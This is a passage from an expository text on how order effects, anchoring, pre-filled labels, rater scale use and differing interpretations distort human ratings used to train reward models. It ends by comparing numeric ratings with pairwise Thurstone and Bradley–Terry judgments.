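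Suppose a person has just rated an ellipse 6 instead of 2. The higher answer raises her next rating by 4 × 0.22, or 0.88 points. If she also rated that ellipse 6 instead of 2 in the earlier round, contrast lowers the next rating by 4 × 0.09, or 0.36 points, leaving a net increase of 0.52 points on a scale from 1 to 7. If the 6 was a slip and she rated the ellipse 2 in the earlier round, contrast doesn't offset the increase, and her next rating rises by the full 0.88 points. For comparison, the regression's predictions of single ellipse ratings had a typical error of 0.67 points.

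Pombo and colleagues conclude that order matters more when the items are more alike. Their four sets of items fit that pattern, but they ranked the sets' similarity by intuition, and the ellipses also involved a different question. Raters' uncertainty would explain the results about as well, since people with no firm view of a picture may lean more on the number they have just given. Across the three sets of photographs, a person's earlier rating of a picture predicted their later rating of it less well where the answer given just before had more influence. Each extra point in the earlier rating went with an extra 0.86 points in the later one for varied photographs, 0.59 for sunsets and 0.45 for fashion pictures. On either explanation, a developer who asks for fine distinctions among similar states should expect more carry-over from one rating to the next than one who mixes very different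 states.

### Faces, ringtones and prices

Ratings shift toward the previous answer by a similar amount across quite different judgments. Huang and colleagues repeated the face experiment with ringtones, which people rated for agreeableness. With all variables measured in standard deviations, the effect of the previous answer was 0.21 for faces and 0.17 for ringtones, and the effect of the previous item was −0.11 for faces and −0.09 for ringtones.

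When Matthews and Stewart had people guess the prices of shoes, each extra £50 in the previous guess raised the next one by about £8, while each extra £50 in the previous pair's real price lowered it by about £2.50. They found the same pattern for chairs. The previous trial explained only about 4% of the variance in guesses, whereas the item's own price explained 42% for shoes and 49% for chairs. Carry-over therefore has a small effect on a single rating, but it shifts ratings in a predictable direction, unlike careless mistakes.

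The contrast effects are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues attribute them to perception, which adapts to one face and so exaggerates the difference from the next. But the regression can produce a negative β₃ even if the previous item has no influence at all. Suppose that a rating is R_t = a + bS_t + e_t, and that the rater's standard wanders a little, so that a share ρ of each error carries over to the next trial. Since the previous error is R_{t−1} − a − bS_{t−1}, the rating becomes

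R_t = (1 − ρ)a + bS_t + ρR_{t−1} − ρbS_{t−1} + u_t,

where u_t is fresh noise. The regression then reports assimilation of ρ and contrast of −ρb. For faces, b was 1.09 and ρ would be 0.21, which gives a contrast of −0.23, exactly the observed value. For shoes, the same calculation gives −0.07, compared with an observed −0.05. A wandering standard could therefore account for the contrast in both experiments. Matthews and Stewart did check for drift by adding the trial number to the regression, and assimilation fell only from 0.16 to 0.12. That check catches a steady rise or fall over the session, but not a standard that wanders up and down.

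A cleaner test is to show the same item after different predecessors. Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, showed 16 students 30 artistic photographs that another group had found neither appealing nor unappealing. Each photograph appeared once after a well-liked picture and once after a disliked one. It scored 0.14 standard deviations higher after the liked picture, so the net effect was assimilation. The liked and disliked pictures themselves differed by 1.0 to 1.5 standard deviations, so roughly a tenth of that difference carried over. The pictures were mostly scenery and the 30 test photographs left people indifferent, which may be why this study found an effect and Pombo and colleagues, who used more varied photographs, did not.

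Huang and colleagues also tested what carries over from one rating to the next. When people spoke their ratings instead of pressing a key, the effect of the previous answer was 0.16 instead of 0.21. Part of the effect may therefore come from the finger staying near the same key, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, faces and ringtones alternated. People's ratings of a face still shifted towards their rating of the ringtone before it, with an effect of 0.07, although a ringtone contains no information about a face. Some of the assimilation therefore seems to come from the previous number alone.

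### Do people judge each item against the one before?

The most detailed theory of these effects comes from the identification experiments with tones and lines. According to the *relative judgment model* of Stewart and colleagues, people in these experiments don't use any lasting memory of how loud or long each stimulus is. They work out each answer as follows.

1. The person perceives the difference between the current stimulus and the previous one. In line with Weber's law, it depends on the ratio of the two intensities, D_n = A ln(X_n/X_{n−1}), where A is a constant for the sense in question.
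2. She confuses this difference with earlier ones, so that a share α of the last difference leaks into it. Still older differences leak in by smaller amounts.
3. She converts the result into steps on the answer scale and adds them to the correct answer for the previous stimulus, which the experimenter has just told her.
4. She picks an answer, with more noise when more answers are possible. If the last of ten tones was number 4 and this one is higher, six answers remain, but if the last was number 6, only four do.

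If the stimuli are evenly spaced and S is their rank, the average answer (leaving out the older differences) is

S_{n−1} + (S_n − S_{n−1}) + α(S_{n−1} − S_{n−2}) = S_n + α(S_{n−1} − S_{n−2}).

Suppose that α is 0.2 and a person hears tones 2, 6 and 5. The step from 6 to 5 is −1, but a fifth of the earlier step of +4 is added to it, so she perceives a step of −0.2 and on average answers 5.8. This moves her answer towards tone 6 and away from tone 2. Experiments in which people identify stimuli and receive feedback show the same pattern, with answers shifting towards the previous stimulus (assimilation) and away from older ones (contrast). Stewart and colleagues found best-fitting values of α from 0.07 to 0.31 across the data they fitted.

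People also got false feedback on a few trials. If the experimenter called the third tone "4", people who then heard the fourth tone tended to answer "5". People would make this mistake if they added the step they perceived between tones to the last feedback. But they might also make it if, as a rival theory holds, they use feedback to keep the ends of the range in memory.

Scott Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected that the model is wrong about large jumps. Under the model, when tone 10 follows tone 1, nine answers are still possible, so the noise should be high and accuracy low. But in Lacouture's experiment on line length, people were most accurate after the largest jumps.

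In reply, Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, fitted the model to every trial of four experiments instead of to summary graphs. Fitted this way, the model did produce higher accuracy after large jumps, partly because these always end at the edge of the range, where there are fewer ways to be wrong. But the increase was still too small. He got a better fit by assuming that people sometimes compare a stimulus with the one two trials back if that one is much closer in magnitude. In the sequence 9, 1, 10, they would judge the 10 against the 9. The change is plausible, but it weakens the central claim because, as Stewart acknowledges, a model that allowed comparison with any earlier stimulus would amount to one with lasting memories.

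Uneven spacing raises a similar problem. If three tones have levels of 54, 60 and 62 decibels, no fixed number of decibels corresponds to one step in the answer. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, suggest that people learn a table that gives an answer for each combination of the previous tone's label and the perceived difference between the two tones. They consider this relative judgment because no tone is linked to a label on its own. A fair objection is that anyone who has learned the table has a lasting memory of the set.

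A more direct test of the model is to ask people to make the comparisons it describes. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, showed 16 students one line at a time from a set of eight, each 16% longer than the next shorter one. The students had to say how many sizes separated each line from the one before. When the same line appeared twice in a row, they answered correctly only 35% of the time, and for the larger jumps they did no better than chance (12.5%). Adding each answer to the true size of the previous line would have identified the current line far less accurately than other people did in an ordinary identification task.

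The result counts against the model but does not refute it. People may use differences they cannot report, and the students had less information because the feedback in this task gave the size of the jump but not the identity of the line. Guest and colleagues still conclude that people rarely, if ever, identify stimuli by relative judgment and more likely compare each one with remembered examples.

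Unlike these participants, raters who label data for a reward model rarely learn the correct answer after each item. Stewart and colleagues assume that a person without feedback adds the perceived step from the previous item to her own previous answer. Someone who judged only this way would carry every error forward in full. If each step added an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, her errors after 100 ratings would have a standard deviation of 5 on a scale without ends. The effect of the previous answer in the regression would also be close to 1, but it was about 0.2 or less for faces, pictures and prices. People evidently rely mostly on something more lasting than the previous item for judgments like these.

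Feedback changes the pattern. When Matthews and Stewart told people the real price of each pair of shoes after their guess, the effect of the previous guess fell from 0.16 to 0.05, no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect of the previous price changed from −0.05 to 0.06, so guesses now leaned towards the previous pair's real price instead of the previous guess. The typical error also fell from £30 to £21.50. Huang and colleagues showed people the average rating of each face after their own. They write that this eliminated the contrast, but a contrast effect of −0.07 remained, and assimilation fell only to 0.14. Most features that people label have no true value to show, and showing the average of other people's ratings would teach raters to agree with that average.

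Longer pauses between items probably don't help either. In the identification experiments that Guest and colleagues review, a longer interval between trials increased contrast and left assimilation unchanged.

### Anchors that the interface supplies

The ringtone's effect on the rating of a face resembles the better-known effect of *anchoring*, in which a number people have just considered pulls their estimate toward it. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65, even though they knew the number came from a wheel.

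Psychologists disagree about what an anchor changes. On one view, it changes what people believe about the thing they are judging. Under Thomas Mussweiler's *selective accessibility* model, which Chang and colleagues discuss, people who compare a thing with a standard look for either similarities or differences. Looking for similarities brings to mind facts that fit the standard and moves their judgment towards it, while looking for differences moves their judgment away.

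Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that an anchor often changes only how people use the response scale. For example, people who have just estimated a small animal's weight in pounds give a lower figure for a giraffe than they otherwise would. On their account, the giraffe seems just as heavy to these people, but a given number of pounds now seems like more. In their experiments, the anchor shifted answers on the scale that people had just used but not related judgments on other scales, which a real change in belief should also have affected.

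The two accounts have different consequences for a learner. Suppose an interface shows a sample rating of 2 before a batch of cup positions. If the sample changes only how a rater uses the scale, it should shift all her ratings in the batch in a similar way. The positions would keep their order, and her answer about which of two cups is closer to the laptop would not change. If the sample changes what she believes about one particular position, that position can move past others in the ranking, and a comparison would contain the error too. A developer can check which effect is present by asking the same question in another form, such as the distance in centimetres. The shifting ringtone ratings fit the scale account better, since a rater's view of a face should not depend on the sound before it.

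Every rater sees a slider's starting value. Pombo and colleagues started theirs at the far left and made people drag it even to give the lowest rating, so nobody could accept the starting value by doing nothing. Starting at the far left might still pull all ratings down. That would hardly affect the comparison they wanted to make between two rounds of ratings, but it would matter to a developer who reads the average rating as a level of harm. Randomizing the starting point would spread the pull in both directions.

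Labels that a model fills in for people to correct are potentially stronger anchors, because they differ from item to item and look like informed answers. Suppose that an annotator's own impression would be x, the model suggests p, and she settles on

y = (1 − λ)x + λp,

where λ is the weight she gives to the suggestion. Take a λ of 0.3 as an illustration. If the true nearness is 8, her impressions are right on average and the model suggests 6, her labels average 7.4. Extra annotators would not correct this, because they all see the same 6.

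The suggestion can still make a single label more accurate. If the annotator's impressions have a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected squared error of her label is 2.25 without the suggestion. With it, the error falls to 0.7² × 2.25 + 0.3² × 2², or 1.46, because she relies less on her own noisy impression. But when nine annotators' labels are averaged, the suggestion raises the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.48. Pre-filled labels therefore suit projects that collect one label per item better than projects that average many.

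Suggested scores also distort the usual checks on quality. Differences between annotators shrink by 30% in this example because everyone moves towards the same number, so agreement improves even where the model is wrong. A developer who tests the model against the corrected labels will find an error of 1.4 points instead of 2. The single reviewer in *RoboReward*, who accepted or rejected scores that were already filled in, could have been influenced in the same way, and accepting a score takes less effort than replacing it. A developer can estimate λ by raising the suggestions by a known amount for a random part of the data. If raising them by 2 points raises the labels by 0.6, λ is 0.3.

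### Random order and fixed order

Carry-over error is most persistent when every rater sees the items in the same order. Suppose one cup position always follows a position that people rate 4 points higher, and the net pull is 0.13 per point, as in the ellipse example. Everyone then rates the later position about half a point too high, and adding raters won't reveal the error.

If each rater sees the items in a separate random order, a given item follows a different one for each rater, which turns most of the bias into noise that averaging reduces. When the preceding ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the shift has a standard deviation of 0.26 in a single rating and only about 0.05 in the average of 25. Shuffling the items once and showing every rater the same order leaves the bias in place.

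In the experiments by Pombo and colleagues, when people rated the ellipses again in the same order, the differences from their first ratings had a standard deviation of 0.92, compared with 1.03 in a new order. The variance of the differences was therefore 20% lower in the same order, probably because much the same order effects were present both times. For the fashion pictures it was 11% lower, and for the sunsets and the varied photographs any reduction was too small to detect. Someone who measures reliability by repeating a list of similar items in the same order will overestimate it.

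Randomizing the order of the states does not fully remove the effect of earlier ratings. Suppose each rating is 0.8 times the current state's true intensity plus 0.2 times the previous rating. Averaged over many random orders, a state's rating is then 0.8 times its true intensity plus 0.2 times the average rating in the batch. These averages preserve the ranking of the states, but the differences between them shrink by a fifth, and the same state gets a higher label in a batch with a higher average.

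Sometimes the states have a natural order, as when a person rates successive moments of a recorded movement. Suppose a robot carries the cup towards the laptop and away again, and the rater uses the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| True nearness | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The rater's scores lag behind the cup's movement, so she rates a nearness of 4 as 3.6 when the cup is approaching the laptop and 4.5 when it is moving away. If most recordings stop when the cup reaches the laptop, the labels come mainly from the approach, and the reward model learns that these positions are safer than they are. Showing the moments in shuffled order prevents the lag. If raters need to see the whole movement, half of them could watch it in reverse, and averaging the ratings would nearly cancel the two errors. This works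 for distance, which looks the same in either direction, but not for a feature such as progress towards a goal.

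## Differences between raters in scale use and in meaning

Shuffling the states evens out order effects, but it leaves the differences that people bring with them. Two raters can look at the same cup positions under the same conditions and disagree in the same direction all afternoon. The earlier formula y = J(H(φ)), in which H stands for perception and J for the response function, helps to locate such a disagreement. With a subscript for rater j, it becomes

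y = J_j(H_j(φ_j(s))).

Raters may turn the same impression into different numbers (J_j). They may perceive different amounts (H_j), for example because one sits where the gap between the cup and laptop looks smaller. Or they may take the property's name to mean different things (φ_j), as when one judges horizontal distance and the other straight-line distance. A developer can often correct for scale use and average over differences in perception. But if raters mean different properties, she has to decide which one she wants before statistics can help.

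### Correcting for scale use

A *response style* is a habit of choosing certain parts of a scale whatever the question. *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* lists four main ones: preferences for agreeing, disagreeing, the ends of the scale and the middle. According to earlier research it cites, these habits are stable over time and across scales. Researchers can measure them with unrelated questions. In *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces*, people rated how much they agreed with 16 such statements, including "I am a homebody", and their score for extreme responding was the share of their answers at either end of the scale.

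The usual repair is to *normalise* each rater's numbers by subtracting her mean, m_j, and dividing by her standard deviation, d_j:

z = (y − m_j)/d_j.

*ELQA* (2022), a study of answers to questions about English, normalised raters' scores because some raters might be more generous than others even if they ranked the answers the same way. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a paper on translation quality, harsh raters' scores are larger in magnitude, so without normalisation they would dominate a ranking based on averages.

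The invented ratings below show when the repair works.

| | Rater | True nearness | Ratings | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same states | Ana | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 |
| | Ben | 2, 5, 8 | 5, 6, 7 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 |
| Different states | Ana | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 |
| | Carl | 6, 8, 10 | 6, 8, 10 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 |

Ben keeps to the middle of the scale, and normalising makes his ratings match Ana's exactly. Ana and Carl use the scale in the same way, and their raw ratings are correct. But Carl's mean is higher because he saw only cups close to the laptop, and normalising removes this difference as if it came from how he uses the scale. A nearness of 4 then gets a label of 1.2 and a nearness of 6 gets a label of −1.2, so a robot that learned from these labels would move towards the laptop.

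Assigning states to raters at random reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If true nearness has a standard deviation of 2.5 and each rater sees 25 random states, the average true nearness per rater still has a standard deviation of 0.5. Having every rater rate the same set of states is safer, because any difference between their mean ratings on that set must come from the raters.

Normalising also assumes that raters' use of the scale differs only by a shift and a stretch. An extreme responder who gives 0, 0, 10 and 10 to states with intensities of 2, 4, 6 and 8 erases differences that rescaling can't restore. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that human judgments often violate such simple models.

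### Splitting the variance

Psychometrics can measure how much raters differ without first explaining why. The standard model writes the rating of state i by rater j as

y_ij = μ + s_i + r_j + (sr)_ij + e_ij,

where μ is the overall mean. The term s_i is how far the state lies above the mean for everyone, and r_j is how far the rater's numbers lie above other people's. The *interaction*, (sr)_ij, is a lasting tendency of this rater to rate this particular state higher or lower than the other terms predict. The residual, e_ij, changes each time she rates it.

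An *intraclass correlation* is a measure of reliability. Its two common versions differ in whether they count the raters' general levels as error:

agreement = σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_r² + σ_sr² + σ_e²),
consistency = σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sr² + σ_e²).

Suppose the variances are 4 for states, 3 for raters, 1 for the interaction and 2 for the residual. Agreement is then 4/10, or 0.4, and consistency is 4/7, or 0.57. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both when they differ, because a gap between them shows that some raters score systematically higher than others. These differences have little effect on the ranking of states if every rater judges every state, but they end up in the labels if each rater sees a different batch.

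With these variance components, a developer reduces error more by adding raters than by collecting repeat ratings from one person. Nine ratings of a state by one person reduce only the residual, so the error variance is 3 + 1 + 2/9, or about 4.2. If nine people each rate the state once, all three terms are divided by nine and the error variance falls to about 0.67.

The rater-by-item interaction can't be separated from the residual unless people rate the same items twice. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, therefore had each participant rate 84 voices or 84 faces twice for one characteristic, on a scale from 1 to 9. For age, gender and health, shared judgments explained more of the variation in ratings than personal ones did. For friendliness, trustworthiness and competence, the two explained about the same amount.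 Much of what looks like noise in a single round of such ratings therefore comes from stable differences between people.

Lavan and Sutherland did not count the rater term r_j as personal judgment, because someone who gives high ratings for attractiveness may find people more attractive than others do, or may just prefer high numbers. Normalising removes the whole term, including any real difference in perception it reflects.

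### Repeatable ratings of another property

A rater whose residual is zero gives perfectly repeatable ratings, but she may still be measuring a property other than the intended one, like the rater who judged straight-line distance. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. They note that consistency checks can't detect the difference.

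In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with a written description of every level. Agreement between single raters still ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30, and it was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". On that scale, Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

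Interviews showed that the gap arose because Experts A and C were rating different properties, though each followed their own rule consistently. Expert C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Normalising each expert's ratings would not reconcile them. Expert C's ratings averaged 2.13, and the published counts imply a standard deviation of about half a point. A 2 from Expert C would become roughly −0.3, and one of the rare 4s would become nearly +4. The pooled labels would depend heavily on a few explicit disclaimers that Expert A did not require.

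Jafari and colleagues also report a negative Krippendorff's alpha (−0.20) for boundaries. Alpha measures agreement and is 0 at chance level. They conclude that when one expert scored high, the others systematically scored low. But a constant gap between raters can by itself produce a negative value. If one rater always answered 4 and another always 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though their scores never moved in opposite directions. Agreement on the other scales may be low partly because the replies came from four capable models and may have had few large differences in quality.

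### Testing whether a question means the same to everyone

Tests of *measurement invariance* look for such problems without interviews. They usually require several questions about one property. For people in group g, the model for the answer to one question is

y = ν_g + λ_g η + ε,

where η is the true amount of the property, λ_g is how strongly the answer rises with it, and ν_g is the answer when η is zero. Researchers then require more and more of the groups to be equal, and check at each step whether the model still fits.

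| Level | What has to be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which property | Nothing numerical yet |
| Metric | The slopes, λ | Relations between the property and other things |
| Scalar | The slopes and the starting points, ν | Average amounts |

If even configural invariance fails, the groups may be answering about different properties, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* rules out comparing their scores. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that with metric invariance, a one-unit increase in the property means the same in each group. One group's answers may still all be higher, though.

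Jafari and colleagues' data suggest a failure at the configural level, though three raters are too few for a formal test. Expert B's ratings of empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, so they hardly distinguished the two. The correlation was 0.40 for Expert A and 0.05 for Expert C, although Expert C's boundary ratings varied too little for the 0.05 to mean much.

*Differential item functioning* is a narrower problem, in which people from two groups answer the same question differently about things with the same overall amount of the property. A test for it can flag a difference in scale use as a difference in meaning. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* warns that response styles can bias conclusions about invariance. If one group prefers the ends of the scale, its answers will differ from the other group's even when both understand the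 question the same way.

Agreement between raters can't replace these tests. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments, most on five-point scales, and fitted a statistical model to estimate the threshold for each step up the scale. On a working scale, each step requires more of the property than the one before. For the question about violence, the thresholds were out of order even though the language models agreed well with one another (alpha = 0.76). Human raters had a similar problem with the question about genocide, so the dataset's creators reduced it to two answers.

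### Agreement in training data for text

Two datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA contain ratings of the same five attributes of chatbot responses. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for each attribute:

- helpfulness, the overall judgment
- correctness, meaning all the relevant facts and no errors
- coherence, meaning clear and consistent expression
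- complexity, or how much expertise it would take to write the response
- verbosity, or the amount of detail.

Each response had only one annotator, so these ratings give no measure of agreement.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used about 1,000 annotators and at least three for each response. They measured agreement with *quadratic-weighted kappa*,

κ = 1 − D_observed/D_chance,

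where D_observed is the average squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same response, and D_chance is what it would be if their ratings were unrelated. A disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | κ at first | κ after improvements | κ in published data | Standard deviation of scores | Implied error of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
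| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Some of the improvement probably came from better ratings, because the researchers clarified the guidelines for unclear cases. But much of it came from discarding ratings. If three annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response, and the researchers kept the three closest ratings. The company that supplied the annotators removed the work of people who often disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped every prompt with a response whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, the published dataset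 excludes about half of all annotations.

Keeping only the three ratings that agree best raises measured agreement even if the ratings contain no information. For example, at least three of any five coin tosses match, so keeping three matching tosses always gives perfect agreement. The effect is smaller on a five-point scale, and HelpSteer2 used the rule only for disputed responses. Still, the first column better indicates what a developer should expect from ordinary annotators.

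### Do concrete properties fare better?

The kappas appear to show that they do not. Verbosity is a descriptive scale from succinct to verbose, as *ORBIT* (2026) points out, yet annotators agreed on it less than on helpfulness. But kappa, like reliability, depends on how much the responses vary. When two annotators have the same mean and spread, the standard deviation of a single rating's error is about

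σ√(1 − κ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The last column of the table gives this figure, and it is between 0.49 and 0.58 for all five attributes. If the published scores are averages of three ratings, the errors come out between 0.61 and 0.67, which is even more alike. Annotators were therefore about equally precise on every attribute. Their kappa for coherence is low mainly because nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.6 out of 4.

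The filtering also favoured helpfulness, since the researchers excluded responses only for disagreement on that attribute. Combining the first column of kappas with the same standard deviations gives an error of about 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity. This comparison is rough because the spread of scores may have been different before filtering, but it suggests that ordinary annotators' scores were closer together for verbosity than for helpfulness.

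Other studies also found better agreement on concrete properties. In *DisaBench*, four raters agreed closely on which type of disability a prompt concerned (an alpha of 0.86) and less well on how harmful it was (0.63). When they labelled chatbot responses as harmful or safe, their agreement was among the highest for physical harm and lowest for pity, where it barely exceeded chance. Lavan and Sutherland's results for age and friendliness fit the same pattern, but the shared part of the age ratings shrank in their second experiment, which used people from a narrower range of ages. Raters therefore agree better on a concrete property only if the states they rate differ in it.

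### Disagreement over harm

Raters disagree about harm mildly in some studies and severely in others. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, annotators disagreed mostly about whether an output was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and almost never chose opposite ends of the five-point scale. This suggests that they differed more in their thresholds than in what they took "harmful" to mean. With the psychiatrists, by contrast, when one expert gave a 4, another almost always gave a 2.

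Traits such as age, politics and ethnicity explain little of why raters differ. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated 150 prompts. Features of the prompts accounted for 27% of the variance in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

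Even these small effects are uncertain. The trait analysis accounted for consistent differences between prompts but not between raters, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as 150 independent pieces of evidence about people with her traits. The model with combined traits also had 24 predictors for 100 people. Even if the predictors were unrelated to the ratings, they would on average explain about a quarter of the differences between raters by chance.

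In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) gave every rater a separate baseline in their model. No rater trait then had a clear effect of its own in either of two datasets, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness. Their method shrinks weak effects towards zero, so small ones may still exist. Some traits did matter in combination with the text. In the offensiveness data, for example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. Subtracting each rater's mean does not remove such an effect, because it is an interaction between rater and state.

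Mishra and colleagues tested whether higher scores from a group reliably meant more severe violations. Raters, grouped by ethnicity, age and gender, scored AI-generated images from 0 to 4. Since true severity is unknown, the researchers compared each group's scores with those of other raters. When they used trained raters who followed written guidelines as the standard, higher scores from Latinx and East Asian groups tracked severity least well, although these groups separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as others did. Groups of Black raters tracked severity least well when the standard was the rest of the crowd. A developer who kept only the raters whose scores best tracked severity would therefore exclude different people depending on the standard. Mishra and colleagues say that their measures are not meant for excluding groups.

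### Error or information?

Wang and colleagues treated disagreement in HelpSteer2 mainly as a fault in the data. They argued that noisy labels can make it harder for a model to learn what earns a higher score, although they accepted that some differences reflect personal preference. A reward model trained on the filtered data scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 also had more annotators per response and more varied responses, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filtering helped. RewardBench also counts only one response in each pair as correct, so ignoring reasonable disagreement doesn't lower a model's score.

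In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings and concluded instead that most disagreement comes from people's tastes, not careless annotation. They inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between two responses' helpfulness scores, and found annotators clearly divided on 24% of pairs. They then looked for causes in samples of the divided pairs, allowing several causes per pair. They identified differences in verbosity as a cause in 44%, formatting in 32%, and errors in the responses in 24%.

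That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators, and examined only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Annotators may well agree on many other pairs that differ as much in length. Disagreement alone also doesn't show that tastes differ, since three people choosing between two responses by coin toss would disagree on three quarters of pairs.

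They found that a reward model trained by regression on combined scores put the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. A policy trained with such a model gets almost as much reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving the response that all annotators prefer.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Telling them apart requires repeated ratings by the same people, which few datasets include. If a rater contradicts herself as often as she contradicts others, the disagreement is noise and should be averaged out, but if she repeats her answer and still differs from the rest, averaging hides a real difference between raters.

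A developer can reasonably treat stable disagreement between raters about distance as error, but disagreement about harm may reflect a difference in values. When the psychiatrists rated boundaries, they disagreed about which property the word named, and perhaps also about what a chatbot owes its users.

When a single rating covers two properties, the average measures a mixture of them that depends on who is on the panel. Suppose that one reply states that it comes from an AI, and another only recommends seeing a doctor. A rater like Expert C gives them 4 and 2, and a rater like Expert A gives them 3 and 4. With one rater of each kind, the first reply averages 3.5 and the second 3. With three raters like Expert A and one like Expert C, the first averages 3.25 and the second 3.5, so the ranking reverses. Asking about the disclaimer and the referral separately would produce two features, and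 the developer would then have to choose their weights openly.

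## Ratings compared with pairwise judgments

A rater who compares two states doesn't need a scale. If a developer asks her which of two cups is nearer the laptop, her answer depends only on which impression is stronger. Her response function doesn't affect the answer, as long as it rises with the impression. Ana, who rated the three cups 2, 5 and 8, and Ben, who rated them 5, 6 and 7, would make the same choices. A standard that drifts during the session also matters less, because it shifts both impressions together. Comparisons don't help when raters take the property to mean different things, so a rater who judges straight-line distance will still sometimes pick a different cup from one who judges horizontal distance.

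The drawback of pairwise judgments is that each choice provides at most one bit of information. It shows the order of two states but not how far apart they are. Estimating those distances requires many choices and an assumption about noise.

### From choice frequencies to a scale

In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the *law of comparative judgment*, which is really a statistical model. He assumed that a stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time, scattered around an average, u. A person who compares two stimuli reports whichever impression happens to be stronger at that moment. If the averages are far apart, she almost always picks the same one, and if they are close, she often switches. The frequency of her choices therefore indicates the distance:

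u_i − u_j = z_ij √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2ρσ_iσ_j).

Here σ_i and σ_j are the standard deviations of the two impressions, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and z_ij is the frequency converted into standard deviations on a normal curve (84% gives 1). In the simplest version, the noise is equal for all stimuli and the errors are independent, so the square root is a constant and z_ij itself serves as the scale. Thurstone's examples included weights and samples of handwriting. He later extended the method to attitudes, for example by having people compare statements about capital punishment. The method therefore suits properties such as harmfulness, which have no physical measure.

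Reward learning mostly uses a close relative, the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(i chosen over j) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

The unit of r is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds. A developer trains a reward model by finding the scores r that make the observed choices most probable. The table converts frequencies into distances under both models, with Thurstone's distances rescaled so that a frequency of 73% corresponds to one unit in both models.

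| How often people choose the stronger item | Bradley–Terry distance (logits) | Thurstone distance (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The model can be checked against the data. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model puts each pair about one logit apart. A and C should then be about two logits apart, and people should choose A over C about 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 75% of the time, no single scale of this kind fits their choices.

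Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. Like a constant bias in ratings, this unidentified constant matters when a robot compares routes of different lengths.

### What unanimous choices hide

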